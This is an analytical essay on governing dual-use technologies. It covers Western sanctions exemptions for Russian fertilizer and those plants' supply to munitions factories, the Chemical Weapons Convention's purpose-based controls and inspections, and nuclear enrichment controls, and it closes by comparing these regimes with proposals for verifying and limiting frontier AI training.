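After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and the European Union sanctioned much of the Russian economy but left its fertilizer trade largely open. They feared that losing Russian fertilizer would raise food prices and cause hunger in poor countries. This policy rests on the argument that fertilizer's benefits are too large to restrict it, and the exemptions protect plants that also supply Russia's munitions industry. The EU began charging rising tariffs on Russian nitrogen fertilizer in July 2025. The United States still had no sanctions on it in September 2026, after a second world fertilizer shock in four years.

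### The exemptions of 2022

A fact sheet from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2022), sets out the American position. The United States had placed no sanctions on making, selling or transporting Russian farm goods, including fertilizer. Sanctions on Russian banks could still have blocked the payments, so the office issued General License 6B, which permits fertilizer transactions that other rules would forbid. The license can cover shipping insurance, and foreign banks can handle these payments without risking American penalties.

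The EU sanctioned several owners of fertilizer companies but not the companies themselves. Riley (2026), in *Closing the Fertilizer Sanctions Loophole*, attributes both policies to concern about food prices at home and about even greater harm to farmers in developing countries. Riley wants the exemptions ended but calls this reasoning understandable for 2022.

EU sanctions on a person also apply to any company that person owns or controls, which weakened the fertilizer exemption. Dmitry Mazepin cut his stake in the fertilizer maker Uralchem from 100 to 48 percent soon after the invasion. Andrey Melnichenko gave up his rights in the trust that owned EuroChem, and his wife took them over. Banks and shippers had to decide whether it was safe to deal with such companies. Later in 2022, Russian producers still had 260,000 tons of fertilizer in European ports and warehouses, and they donated it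 for use in Africa. The United Nations arranged the first shipment, 20,000 tons for Malawi.

On 22 July 2022, as part of the agreements that reopened Ukraine's grain exports, the UN signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the Russian Federation and the Secretariat*. The UN Secretariat agreed to press governments and companies to exempt Russian food and fertilizer in practice, and to deal with obstacles in finance, insurance and logistics. The memorandum repeatedly names ammonia among the goods to exempt, so it covers the raw material for munitions as well as finished fertilizer.

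The memorandum created no legal obligations. Africanews (2025) reported that Russia let it lapse in July 2025, after three years, complaining that growing Western sanctions had prevented its full implementation. The American exemption continued after the memorandum lapsed.

### Plants that supply farms and munitions factories

Reuters (2024) analysed more than 600,000 rail shipments of chemicals from the start of the invasion to September 2024. Five companies had supplied over 75 percent of the key chemicals that reached some of Russia's largest explosives factories by rail. Two of them, EuroChem and Uralchem, are fertilizer makers. EuroChem's plants at Nevinnomyssk and Novomoskovsk supplied the Sverdlov factory, which makes explosives for artillery shells and missiles. Reuters calculated that the nitric acid from Novomoskovsk alone would have been enough for about 500,000 large shells.

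EuroChem replied that it was not part of the defence sector, that fertilizer made up 97 percent of its output and that it designed none of its products for military use. These claims do not rule out sales to a munitions factory. Uralchem said the information about its shipments was incorrect. A more serious uncertainty is how much of the acid went into weapons, because explosives factories also supply civilian customers such as mines. Bloomberg (2025) obtained plans for further acid deliveries to 11 factories, but neither news agency could establish the amount used in weapons.

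Only a very small part of what these companies make goes into munitions. According to Reuters, Uralchem sent the Sverdlov factory about 33,000 tons of ammonium nitrate and nitric acid in 31 months, or about 13,000 tons a year. Riley puts Uralchem's nitrogen production at roughly 6 million tons a year, so these deliveries were about 0.2 percent of that. Counting road deliveries and shipments to other munitions factories would raise the share, but probably not by enough to matter to the company's farm customers.

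Trade sanctions are a poor way to stop Russia making shells. A fertilizer company that lost every foreign customer could still supply the munitions factories from a fraction of its capacity, and the Russian state would make sure it did. Sanctions can reduce the money Russia earns from fertilizer, which is a different aim. *For crops and bombs*, by the Ukrainian NGO NAKO, links 56 Russian entities to contracts for supplying the explosives industry, worth at least $98 million in total. Russia's fertilizer exports brought in $13.9 billion in 2024 alone.

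Ukraine has attacked the plants themselves. In October 2026 its drones struck Novomoskovsk (Mukhina 2026, *Nearly 5,000 tons of nitric acid for Russia's military-industrial complex*). On 26 November drones reached Nevinnomyssk, which can make up to 1 million tons of ammonia a year (Fenbert 2026, *Ukrainian drones attack key Russian fertilizer plant linked to explosives production*). The regional governor said that 12 of 88 drones had reached the plant's grounds (Kommersant 2026, *Губернатор Ставропольского края рассказал об атаке ВСУ на «Невинномысский Азот»*). The independent Russian channel Astra concluded that they had hit the power station across the street, which supplies the plant with energy.

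Ukraine had not commented on that attack when Fenbert's report appeared, but Ukrainian writers have been open about the purpose of the campaign. According to a commentary in LB.ua (2026), strikes on nitrogen plants are meant to slow the production of glide bombs and artillery shells and to reduce the money available for the war. It is unclear how much production Russia has lost. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine sets a Russian pipeline hub alight*, counts at least seven earlier attacks on Nevinnomyssk, so none of them can have shut the plant permanently.

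Destroying an ammonia plant also cuts the fertilizer supply, which the sanctions exemptions were meant to protect. If the Nevinnomyssk plant closed for a year, the world would lose up to 820,000 tons of nitrogen, about 0.8 percent of the nitrogen that farmers apply each year as mineral fertilizer. Ukraine has evidently decided that this loss is acceptable, or that other producers will cover it.

### Europe's tariffs from July 2025

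Russia gained customers in Europe during the war partly because it had cut Europe's gas supply. Ammonia makers get their hydrogen from natural gas, and in August 2022 European gas cost over €340 per megawatt-hour, compared with €9 to €29 in the decade before the pandemic. At the height of the crisis, European companies had shut down 70 percent of their ammonia production, while Russian producers still had cheap gas. According to Riley's figures, EU imports of Russian nitrogen fertilizer rose from 1.6 million tons in 2020 to over 2.6 million in 2024, not counting mixed fertilizers.

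The EU responded with *Regulation (EU) 2025/1227 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which raises duties on nitrogen fertilizer from Russia and Belarus in steps. In the first year, importers paid 6.5 percent of the price plus €40 to €45 a ton. By 2028 the duty will reach €315 or €430 a ton, depending on the product, according to the European Parliament's *Modification of customs duties applicable to imports of certain goods* (2025). Russian urea sold for an average of about $375 a ton in 2025. At that price, the first-year duty added about a fifth to the cost, and even the lower final rate would nearly double it.

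Importers have to pay the final tariff rate early if imports exceed a yearly limit. The limit was 2.7 million tons for the year to June 2026, and it falls to 1.8 million the next year and 0.9 million the year after. In 2023, the EU imported 3.6 million tons of urea and other nitrogen fertilizer from Russia.

In the regulation's preamble, the EU uses food security as an argument *for* restricting Russian fertilizer, because European farms need a European nitrogen industry and cheap Russian imports could ruin it. The EU also responds to the worry about poor countries by pointing out that the duties apply only to goods entering the EU, so Russia can still ship fertilizer through European ports to Africa or Latin America, and may have more to sell there. This is a claim about marginal benefit, since other countries can still use the fertilizer that Europe gives up.

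The EU left ammonia out of the new duties, so European factories could keep importing it and turning it into fertilizer. Defence24 reported that in April 2026 the EU set an annual quota of 688,000 tons on ammonia imports. The European Commission (2026) said the quota was meant "to cap existing imports". Riley's figures imply that the EU bought roughly 650,000 tons in 2025, so the quota limits growth in imports but cuts them little or not at all.

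European farmers had reason to object, because the tariffs protect fertilizer makers at farmers' expense. CAP Reform's *Europe's fertiliser dilemma* describes a long-standing conflict between the industry, which asks for protection from imports, and farmers, who need cheap nitrogen. Farmers also face the EU's carbon charge on imports, which started in January 2026 and which Riley expects to add €30 to €80 a ton at first. It applies to fertilizer from every country outside the EU scheme, so it may affect more farmers than the tariffs on Russian fertilizer do in their early years.

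The effect on trade is still hard to measure. European buyers stocked up in late 2025 to avoid the carbon charge, so imports would have fallen in early 2026 even without the tariffs on Russia, and they fell sharply. In July 2026, the first month of the second tariff year, the value of Russian fertilizer sold to the EU was the lowest of the year, according to EU statistics cited in Lenta.ru's *Евросоюз сократил до минимума закупки ключевой российской продукции* (2026). Prices were still well above their January level, so the tonnage was probably low too.

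### The supply shock of 2026

In the spring of 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz tested these policies by holding back fertilizer from the Gulf without affecting Russia's export routes. The price of Russian urea loaded at Baltic ports rose from about $418 a ton in February to between $563 and $586 by 13 March (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia supplies about 23 percent of the world's ammonia exports and 14 percent of its urea exports, and importers in Nigeria and Ghana were already buying Russian fertilizer for the third quarter (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

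The EU did not restore its exemption in response to the shock. It adopted the ammonia quota in April, while prices were high, and in May it suspended import duties on nitrogen fertilizer for a year, excluding Russia. These duty-free imports are limited to the amount the EU bought at standard tariff rates in 2024 plus 20 percent of what it bought from Russia and Belarus, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lifts tariffs on nitrogen fertilisers but excludes Russia amid wartime sanctions*. The additional 20 percent allowed other suppliers to replace part of the Russian supply.

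The Commission expected the suspension to save farmers and the fertilizer industry €60 million. It also planned €540 million in direct relief, which national governments could top up to about €1.5 billion, according to Europe Sun's *EU to mobilise 540 million financial relief for farmers facing fertiliser crisis*. Most of this relief was for damage that the tariffs on Russian fertilizer had not caused. Between 2025 and mid-March 2026, the price of Russian urea rose by about $200 a ton, nearly three times the first-year duty, and fertilizer from other countries also became more expensive.

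The United States kept its exemption and had already, for separate reasons, given Russian producers a tariff advantage. In 2025 it put tariffs of 10 to 15 percent on fertilizer from Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Nigeria, Trinidad and Israel, but not from Russia. Officials reasoned that the United States had already penalized Russia by withdrawing its normal trade status. That had almost no effect on fertilizer, because the older tariff schedule that then applied to Russia charges little or nothing on it. Russian sales surged until Washington lifted most of its fertilizer tariffs over the following winter. Canadian potash still faced a tariff in September 2026 (Riley 2026, *Russian Fertilizer*).

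### Who gained and who paid

Russian producers clearly gained. They earned $13.9 billion from fertilizer exports in 2024, only about 5 percent of what Russia received for oil and gas, but these exports faced far fewer restrictions. Unearthed (2026), Greenpeace's investigative journalism project, estimates that higher prices gave Russian companies an extra £500 million in the first three months of the Iran war. That is close to a fifth of their average quarterly export earnings in 2024.

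However, ending the exemptions would not have cost Russia all of its export revenue. Brazil paid Russia nearly $22 billion for fertilizer between 2020 and 2025, by NAKO's count, and India and China are also large customers. If Europe and the United States stopped buying, Russia would sell more to these countries, probably at a lower price and with higher shipping costs. It would lose the discount, the extra freight, and the revenue from any fertilizer it could not sell. This redirection would limit the damage to both the food supply and Russia's war budget.

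European fertilizer makers lost sales to Russian competitors because the market stayed open, though they lost much more from expensive gas. Riley cites an estimate that Europe may have permanently lost about half its fertilizer capacity. He adds that this also matters militarily, because some of these plants supply nitric acid to Europe's explosives makers. France had wanted ammonia plants in 1919 for the same two purposes, fertilizer and explosives.

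Farmers bear at least part of the cost of the tariffs. If imports had reached the first-year limit of 2.7 million tons at 2025 prices, the duty would have been about €170 million, although Russian sellers may have absorbed some of it by cutting prices. The duty per ton will be much higher in the later steps but should apply to far fewer tons.

The exemptions helped poor countries mainly by letting them keep buying from a major exporter when fertilizer was scarce. These countries still paid world prices, which the exemptions did not make affordable. Sri Lanka had access to Russian fertilizer in 2022 but had run out of foreign currency.

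### Food supply or replaceable trade?

The exemptions protected food supply in 2022, at least by keeping a severe shortage from getting worse. Europe's ammonia makers had closed most of their plants, urea prices were near record highs, and no other exporter could have replaced Russia within a season. Blocking payments or insurance for Russian cargoes worldwide would have hurt the poorest buyers most. Manish Raizada, a Canadian agriculture professor, told Reuters in 2024 that sanctions on Russian chemical companies could endanger hundreds of millions of small farmers while doing only minor damage to Russia's economy.

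In 2024, Peter Harrell, who had worked on the Russia sanctions in the White House, told Reuters that the balance might have changed because importing countries had been given time to find other suppliers. This was reasonable then, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 weakened the argument. Some of the obvious alternatives to Russia were in the Gulf, and African importers turned to Russia when the strait closed. A country that had switched from Russian to Qatari urea would have lost its new supplier within two years.

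Keeping the EU's own market open is harder to justify on these grounds after the first year or two. The 3.6 million tons that Europe imported in 2023 contained between 1.1 and 1.7 million tons of nitrogen, depending on the mix of products. Even if Russia had sold none of it elsewhere, the world would have lost between 1 and 2 percent of its fertilizer nitrogen. Russia could have sold most of it to countries that Europe's replacement suppliers had previously served. The EU could also afford to compensate its farmers, as it showed in 2026.

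The American import exemption has the weakest connection to food. The United States has its own cheap gas and a large nitrogen industry, and in 2025 it was charging tariffs on fertilizer from several friendly countries while letting Russian fertilizer in duty-free. A government mainly worried about food prices would not have done that. By then, other suppliers could have replaced at least part of the trade the exemption protected.

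No one has compared harvests with and without the exemptions, so these judgments rest on which suppliers could have replaced which others, and how quickly. The EU and the United States can restrict their own purchases at a modest cost, as long as they leave payments, insurance and shipping open for everyone else. Riley wants Western governments to go further by also replacing Russian fertilizer in developing countries and using sanctions to undermine Russia's capacity to export. This would first require other producers to have spare capacity equal to about a seventh of the world's urea exports and almost a quarter of its ammonia exports, much of it outside the Gulf.

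## The Chemical Weapons Convention: controlling purposes and listed chemicals

The sanctions on Russia spared its ammonia plants, although some of them also supply explosives factories. To control chemical weapons, governments regulated the chemical industry but let companies continue making and selling their products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans using toxic chemicals as weapons and making or keeping them for that purpose. It also opens part of the civilian chemical industry to inspectors.

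The convention has 193 members. They declared 72,304 tons of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and had destroyed all of it by July 2023. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verified the destruction and also inspects civilian plants.

### A ban on purposes

The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. All toxic chemicals count as weapons unless their owner holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its chemical action on the body can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whether or not it is on a list.

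The treaty's permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research and medicine, according to the list published by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. The US government's *Industry Compliance Programme* (2006) also mentions law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on a crowd, but an army that fires it at enemy troops breaks the convention. The quantity of a chemical must also fit the permitted purpose, a condition that covers cases such as a cosmetics company holding a hundred times more of a toxic ingredient than its products could use.

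Ammonia is toxic, so a shell filled with it to poison people is a chemical weapon, but an army can legally fill the same shell with explosive made from ammonia.

A rule about purposes also covers chemicals that nobody has listed yet. The nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 was not on the convention's lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Members added agents of its type to the lists only in 2019.

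### Schedules, declarations and inspections

Inspectors can't observe intentions, so they work from lists of chemicals. The convention has three, called schedules. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) explains that they roughly reflect how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare. Most other carbon compounds fall into a fourth group, called unscheduled discrete organic chemicals. The thresholds below come from OPCW's *Section B Industrial Declarations* (2008), and the inspection numbers from Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*.

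| Group | What it contains | Yearly amount that a site must declare | Inspections planned for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents such as sarin, and ingredients with little or no other use | Almost any production | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some commercial use | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 ton, depending on the chemical | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | More than 30 tons | 19 |
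| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | More than 200 tons, or 30 tons of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 169 |

A chemical can be on a schedule and still be sold commercially. Phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, is on Schedule 3, but plastics makers use it in very large quantities. Triethanolamine, also on Schedule 3, is a common ingredient of cosmetics and cement additives. Companies can sell both to buyers in any member country. Before a sale to a non-member, the exporting government must get a certificate from the buyer's government stating how the chemical will be used. Mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical need no declaration, which exempts many consumer products.

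Most inspections go to sites that make no listed chemical. According to the British guidance, these sites matter because their equipment is versatile, so some could switch to making weapons. There are too many to visit regularly. Gulay and Forman count 4,278 in 2015, so the 169 planned inspections covered 4 percent of them. At that rate, the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years.

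The OPCW therefore tries to pick the sites that matter most. It gives each one a score:

Score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of organic chemical plants on the site. M depends on how much they produce, G on the kind of product, P on whether any plant makes compounds of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and A on whether inspectors have been there before. The OPCW then divides each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score. It draws 85 percent of first inspections from the top third, 10 percent from the middle and 5 percent from the bottom, so a site in the top third is about 17 times as likely to be inspected as one in the bottom third. In 2021 the median score was 47 in the top third and 1 in the bottom (OPCW, 2022).

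### Where fertilizer falls

A plant that makes only ammonia has nothing to declare. Ammonia isn't on any of the schedules, and it isn't an organic chemical because it contains no carbon. The same is true of nitric acid and ammonium nitrate.

Urea contains carbon and counts as a discrete organic chemical. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) list it under a product code for declarations that also covers methanol, ethanol, formaldehyde and a few other bulk products. A urea plant making 1,000 tons a day would pass the 200-ton threshold in about five hours, so in practice every commercial urea plant is over it. Calcium cyanamide, the fertilizer that supplied German explosives makers in the First World War, appears to be declarable under the same definition.

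The duty to declare a chemical depends more on whether chemists class it as organic than on its military usefulness. A fertilizer company must declare the urea it sells to rice farmers, which is organic, but not the inorganic nitric acid it sends to a shell factory. This makes sense for a treaty on chemical weapons, since neither product has much to do with them.

The burden on fertilizer makers is small. On the British form, they report the number of plants on the site, a production range and a product code, but not trade secrets or exact tonnages. When choosing plants to inspect, the OPCW gives less weight to six bulk products that it considers barely relevant to the convention, and urea is very likely one of them. That reduces a urea plant's chance of inspection, although the plant could still rank near the top in a country with little other chemical industry.

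The convention regulates what people do with chemicals and barely restricts the production of useful ones, so it has not reduced any farmer's supply of urea. The second premise of the benefit argument, that restricting the core technology forfeits the benefit, is therefore a weak objection to this kind of control.

### What industry wanted, and what the regime costs

Chemical companies had influence over the treaty because governments needed their cooperation. The companies worried that inspectors would learn trade secrets and that firms with no connection to weapons would be burdened with paperwork. They also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas after Iraq made it from imported ingredients during its war with Iran. During the 1980s, industry associations advised the negotiators and companies hosted trial inspections. In 1989 the Australian government brought officials and industry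 representatives together in Canberra to discuss the draft.

Several rules reflect these interests. Companies can mark their declarations with one of several levels of confidentiality, the highest of which covers information whose release would seriously damage commercial secrecy. Some seats on the OPCW's Executive Council go to the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in each region (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The limits on trade with non-members also gave companies a reason to want their governments to join, and the main American chemical industry association lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997.

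The regime is cheap. OPCW members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026 (OPCW, 2025), about half of what the first year of EU tariffs on Russian fertilizer could have raised. Verification of all kinds accounts for €33.2 million. Even if the 210 industry inspections planned for the year used all of that money, each would cost about €158,000. Companies also spend time on declarations and on hosting inspectors, and some of this effort achieves nothing. In 2008 the OPCW traced about half of its unnecessary inspections of sites declared for unscheduled chemicals to misread rules, for example when a site declared polymers that did not need to be declared. About another 40 percent happened because governments had not updated their lists.

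Member governments are still struggling to fund the OPCW. Before the pandemic it carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and India urged it in *Agenda Item 13* (2025) to return to that number in 2027. In November 2026 a quarter of the year's budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). The gap is about €21 million. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new director-general, announced that some work would stop from 1 December (RIA Novosti, *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам*, 2026) and warned that operations could halt from 1 January (Kommersant, *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*, 2026).

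### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). By January 2026 the OPCW had issued four reports naming Syria as the perpetrator of chemical attacks (OPCW, 2026). The usual weapon was chlorine, which killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018.

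Syria had also hidden part of its programme. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look for the rest. More than 100 locations may have been involved, and inspectors had visited 20 by spring 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). With more freedom to search, inspectors might have found these bombs years earlier.

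Better inspections would have done little to stop Syria's air force from using chlorine as a weapon. Chlorine is on none of the convention's schedules and contains no carbon, so nobody has to declare it. Waterworks need it to make water safe to drink, so cutting off Syria's supply would have exposed millions of people to disease.

The ban on purposes worked in that it made every chlorine attack illegal and gave investigators grounds to name the attacker, but the response failed. Members suspended Syria's rights in the OPCW only in 2021, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) notes that the organization's staff can't open an investigation into alleged use without a request from a member state. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another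 at 12 hours' notice, and the accused country has no right to refuse, but no government asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

Syria is therefore mainly evidence of weak enforcement, but it also shows a limit of end-use control. Such a rule leaves the dangerous material with the user and relies on the threat of punishment, which is weak when the user is a government with a powerful ally. Restricting the core technology could prevent the harm, but for chlorine the loss of clean water would have been out of all proportion to the harm prevented.

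Inspections are still much better than a bare promise. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also bans a purpose but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that, according to Wasil and colleagues, employed over 50,000 people. Other countries learned its true size only when scientists defected. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system for that treaty in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets and partly because it thought countries could still hide violations.

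### Why explosives have no such regime

Governments could write a similar treaty for explosives. It would ban their military use but allow mining and quarrying, and it would require producers of nitric acid and ammonium nitrate to declare their customers. The rail shipments that Reuters uncovered from Russian fertilizer plants to explosives factories would violate it. Compliance would be difficult to check because mines and armies buy some of the same products, but inspectors already face that problem with phosgene.

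The main obstacle is that governments don't want to give up explosives. Every army depends on them for its shells, bombs and missiles, and the right of self-defence would mean little without them. Chemical weapons were much easier to renounce. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) describes a general view that they have little military use and pose too great a risk to civilians. Legal rules against them also go back more than a century (CSIS, *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*). A ban on a purpose needs broad agreement that the purpose is wrong, and no such agreement exists for explosives.

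The convention carefully leaves out explosives. It permits military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity. It also exempts sites that make only explosives from declaring their output, even though TNT is an organic chemical like urea, and urea plants must file declarations. The exemption probably exists because governments wanted to keep foreign inspectors out of munitions works and because these sites had little bearing on poison gas.

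The need for food doesn't explain why governments never tried to control explosives this way, because a ban on military explosives would have let farmers keep using fertilizer, just as the ban on chemical weapons let waterworks keep using chlorine. The benefits of ammonia are a reason to keep ammonia plants open, but not to let them supply armies.

### Lessons for AI, and where the comparison strains

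Researchers who want international rules for AI often study the convention. Wasil and colleagues compare it with four other arrangements, including the inspection system for nuclear energy, and conclude that any agreement on AI will probably need effective verification. They also recommend sharing benefits to encourage countries to join, as the OPCW does by supporting peaceful chemistry. They expect governments that see greater danger from AI to accept more intrusive inspections of its developers, despite concerns about secrecy.

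Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite the convention as a model for much stricter controls. They want governments to track and license specialized chips so that they can stop anyone from training an AI model with more than a set amount of compute, meaning the number of calculations that go into it. The proposal borrows the convention's verification methods but would restrict the core technology, which the convention avoids doing for chemistry by leaving producers free.

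Al Ramiah and colleagues chose compute because it can be counted. Chemical inspectors have a similar advantage, since a kilogram of sarin is equally deadly in any factory and a laboratory can identify it from a tiny sample. An AI model's capabilities are much harder to measure. Testing can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a model that passes every test may still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

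Counting compute avoids that problem, but better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a fixed limit becomes looser every year. Chemical thresholds would have the same weakness if the amount of phosgene needed to kill someone kept shrinking. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly lower the limit, using broad tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute. Their system would then still depend on capability tests, though less directly.

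The condition about types and quantities is even harder to apply to AI. An inspector can compare a company's stock of a chemical with the products it sells and ask where the rest went. But the same copy of an AI model can help one user design a medicine and another design a poison, so an inspector can't learn how the model is being used by counting copies. Enforcing a rule about purposes would require observing how people use the model, which becomes very difficult once they can run it on their own computers.

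Inspectors would have one advantage with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because only a few companies can train such models and they need huge data centres to do it. The OPCW inspects about 4 percent of unscheduled chemical sites a year, whereas an AI inspectorate of similar size could visit every frontier developer several times a year.

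## Nuclear fuel: a promised civilian benefit with a controlled core technology

Governments have been much stricter with nuclear energy than with industrial chemistry. In the 1950s they promised cheap electricity worldwide but restricted uranium enrichment, the core technology behind reactor fuel and one kind of atomic bomb. Countries that can't enrich uranium can still buy fuel and run reactors. So governments tried to keep the benefit while controlling the core technology, a combination that is impossible according to the benefit argument.

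### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bomb makers prefer about 90 percent. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, because the operator can feed the product back in and enrich it again.

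Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.3 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Work per kg of uranium-235 in the product | Compared with 90% |
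|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Power reactors | 138 | 65% |
| 20% | Research reactors | 192 | 89% |
| 60% | Almost no civilian use | 209 | 97% |
| 90% | Bombs | 214 | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, when the plant removes a large amount of uranium-238. A large power reactor uses about 20 tons of fuel a year, which takes about 125,000 units of enrichment work to produce. Inspectors assume that a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which takes about 5,400 units. A plant big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make material for about 23 bombs a year.

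Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, another bomb material. A country that wants the plutonium has to extract it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant, so governments restrict reprocessing as well.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Early in 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked a group of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their work became the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946).

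The consultants first considered outlawing atomic bombs and sending inspectors to check, and unanimously rejected this obvious plan as inadequate. Civilian and military work shared many steps, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions behind lawful activity. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Countries would also suspect each other of cheating, which would give each of them a reason to cheat.

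They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything dangerous, and divided the field like this:

| Open to countries and companies, with light supervision | Reserved for the authority |
|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium |
| Small research reactors | Enriching uranium |
| Power reactors that use "denatured" fuel | Making and extracting plutonium |
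| | Research on atomic explosives |

Under this plan, anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets people keep toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. The consultants' rule is far easier to check, but it requires countries to give up whole industries.

Denatured fuel contains other material that makes it unsuitable for bombs until someone carries out a difficult separation. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Their idea has held up well for uranium, since today's reactor fuel is in effect denatured, but badly for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium from a power reactor's fuel cycle. Even in 1946, the State Department's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*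 included a follow-up statement meant to correct public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing offered.

Under the plan, the public would have lost little or no electricity. The authority's own reactors would generate power while making fuel for the others, so the consultants expected those reactors to produce about half of all atomic power. They considered and rejected a proposal to suppress the technology and outlaw further research. They also thought the benefits would make control easier, because talented engineers would rather develop power plants than work as police.

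The version that the United States took to the United Nations later that year would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working, while everyone else gave up the chance to build any. The Soviet Union rejected it. After that, each country that could afford it developed its own nuclear industry.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan at the United Nations in December 1953. In his speech, *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower Library, 1953), he called for the nuclear powers to give uranium and other nuclear material to a new agency. The agency would store it safely and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity, especially in "power-starved areas". To Eisenhower, a great advantage was that governments could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection.

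The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the main distributor of nuclear fuel. It did not stock a reserve of reactor fuel until 2019, in Kazakhstan. Meanwhile, governments sold reactors and trained foreign scientists directly, sometimes with poor safeguards. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

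The main bargain came in 1968. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office, recognizes five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. Everyone else who joins promises not to acquire one. Three articles deal with civilian uses:

- **Article III** requires the other members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. It also forbids every member to export nuclear material, or equipment for making it, to these countries without safeguards.
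- **Article IV** protects an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a country keeps its promise not to acquire weapons. Members also agree to share equipment and knowledge.
- **Article V** promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at the lowest possible price.

Nuclear safeguards are mainly a system of accounting. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration using their own measurements, cameras and seals. Safeguards can't stop a government from taking the material, but they may give other countries enough warning to respond. A member can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

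In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Article V wrote this forecast benefit into the treaty, which now looks very odd because almost nothing useful came of it. The idea gave India an excuse for testing a bomb in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. The world later lost very little by giving up the idea.

### Buying fuel instead of enriching it

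The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, so exporting countries added their own restrictions. After India's test they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, printed in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.6/Part 1* (2003), originally called for members to "exercise restraint" with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and to encourage alternatives to plants under purely national control. The stricter text published by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2012) says members should not authorize these exports unless the buyer meets a list of conditions, starting with membership of the treaty.

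These rules are voluntary, and they have failed in important cases. Iran got its first centrifuge designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had taken them from a European company. Still, about 30 countries run power reactors, and fewer than half of them enrich uranium. South Korea gets about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and imports all its enriched uranium.

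The Allies' 1946 plan to supply Germany with imported nitrogen rested on the same idea, but the idea works much better for nuclear fuel. Ten large reactors need only about 200 tons of fuel a year, so a government can store several years' supply in case of an embargo. Reactor owners have usually had several suppliers to choose from, unlike German farmers in 1946. Unlike imported ammonium nitrate, imported reactor fuel is of little use to an army, because making a uranium bomb from it would require an enrichment plant.

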